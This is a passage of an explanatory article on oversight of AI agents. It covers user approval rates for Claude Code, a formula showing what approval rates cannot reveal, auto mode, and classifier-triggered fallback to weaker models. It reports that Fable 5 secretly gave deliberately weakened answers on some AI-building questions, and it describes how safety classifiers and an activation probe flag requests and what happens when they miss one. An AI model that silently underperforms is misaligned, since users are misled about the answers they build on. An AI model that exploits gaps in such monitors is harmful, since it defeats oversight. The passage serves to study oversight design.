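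As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. According to Blockchain News's summary of the February 2026 study, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

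This could reflect justified trust, but according to the study's text, reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), part of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. Users who switch off approvals have fewer chances to reject an action beforehand, so some of their interruptions may replace rejections. Interrupting an action is a weaker safeguard than rejecting it beforehand when the action is quick and irreversible. A user may have minutes to stop an agent that is rewriting a program, but a deletion can finish before the user has read the command.

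### What an approval rate can and cannot show

A 97% approval rate might mean that users approve without reading, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. Let d be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that users reject, and f the share of harmless ones they reject. Then

**approval rate = 1 − [dc + (1 − d)f]**

One known number cannot determine three unknown ones. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful. One reads them all, and the other rejects 3% at random:

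| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 30 | 1 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 0 | 29 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The 39% rejection rate for plans is also inconclusive. It suggests that people pay attention to plans, but a plan gives them more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong programming library.

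The approval rate also excludes the many requests that users have turned off in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rules allowing certain shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. It measures c directly. Its result can also be used to estimate when a request is worth making. Let m be the share of harmful actions that the check misses. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, harm follows a check only when the action is harmful and the check misses it, so r in the decision rule equals pm. The rule p > r + k/L becomes

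**p(1 − m) > k/L**

Suppose a harmful action costs $1,000 and an interruption costs 10 cents of a developer's time. If testers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, asking them saves money only if more than about one action in 1,360 is harmful. If they catch 5%, as they did late in a session, the threshold rises to one in 500. For a classifier that catches 89%, the threshold would be one in 8,900, even if each check also cost 10 cents.

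Each request may also make the user less attentive to the next, an effect this calculation omits. Asking about harmless actions can therefore make the user more likely to approve harmful ones. A developer who adds a request "just to be safe" should include this effect in k.

### Fewer and clearer requests

Anthropic has reduced how often its agents ask the user before acting. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most other Claude apps. Codex has a similar setting called Auto-review.

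Anthropic also compared sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

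Agents can also make their requests more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a request in ChatGPT Actions, OpenAI's feature for connecting ChatGPT to other services, that reads "Allow this action?" without any context, so the user has to guess what they are approving. A useful request before a purchase would show the seller, the total price and whether the order can be cancelled. For a command, it would show which files would change and whether the user could restore them.

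The answers a user can choose from also matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI distinguish approval of a single action from permission for the rest of a session or longer. In the system tested in *Options, Not Clicks*, "Always Allow" applied only within a specific boundary, such as certain files, rather than to everything the tool could do, so a careless click granted less access.

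### Falling back to another model

An AI system can also fall back without asking anyone, by passing a request to a different model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and several later models, usually because of the subject of the request. Anthropic considers these models capable enough in some fields to help people cause serious harm, so a less capable model answers instead, which guards against misuse more than against mistakes.

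Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* list what happens to flagged requests:

| Subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
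| Some work on building frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | An Opus model may answer | Blocked | Blocked |

Classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the user never wrote can trigger the fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the cybersecurity check in Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) and passes suspicious cases on for a further check.

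Users see a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. If they turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers using the models through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves, or they receive a refusal code.

Anthropic was at first less open about some questions on building advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to them without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this only in a paragraph of a 319-page document, and changed course after researchers and developers objected. Telling users that a weaker model has answered lets them check the result more carefully or look for help elsewhere. Without that notice, they may blame their own question or build on a weakened answer.

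Anthropic's help pages say that most requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 do not trigger a fallback, but that people doing cybersecurity work with Fable 5 should expect high rates. The pages do not give an overall rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. This implies that the safeguards stopped roughly four questions in ten.

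On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the fallback lowers the pass rate. Anthropic has also revised its safeguards since Fable 5's release.

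Unlike the fixed rules in a data centre, Opus 4.8 is a large neural network whose answers nobody can list in advance, so its developers rely on tests and on experience with the model in use. The fallback limits capability. Anthropic's safety documentation says that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers reliably detect such tasks. If a classifier misses a request, Fable 5, the more capable model, answers it.

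Fixed rules would be more predictable, but they could do little except refuse an open-ended question. A second model can still help a biology student whose harmless question set off the classifier. A false alarm therefore does less harm, so Anthropic can use broader triggers than it could if it refused every flagged request.

After a fallback, the conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. This prevents the repeated switching that can be a problem in automatic controllers. However, the flagged message is still part of the conversation, so it can trigger the fallback again after the user switches back unless they edit it.
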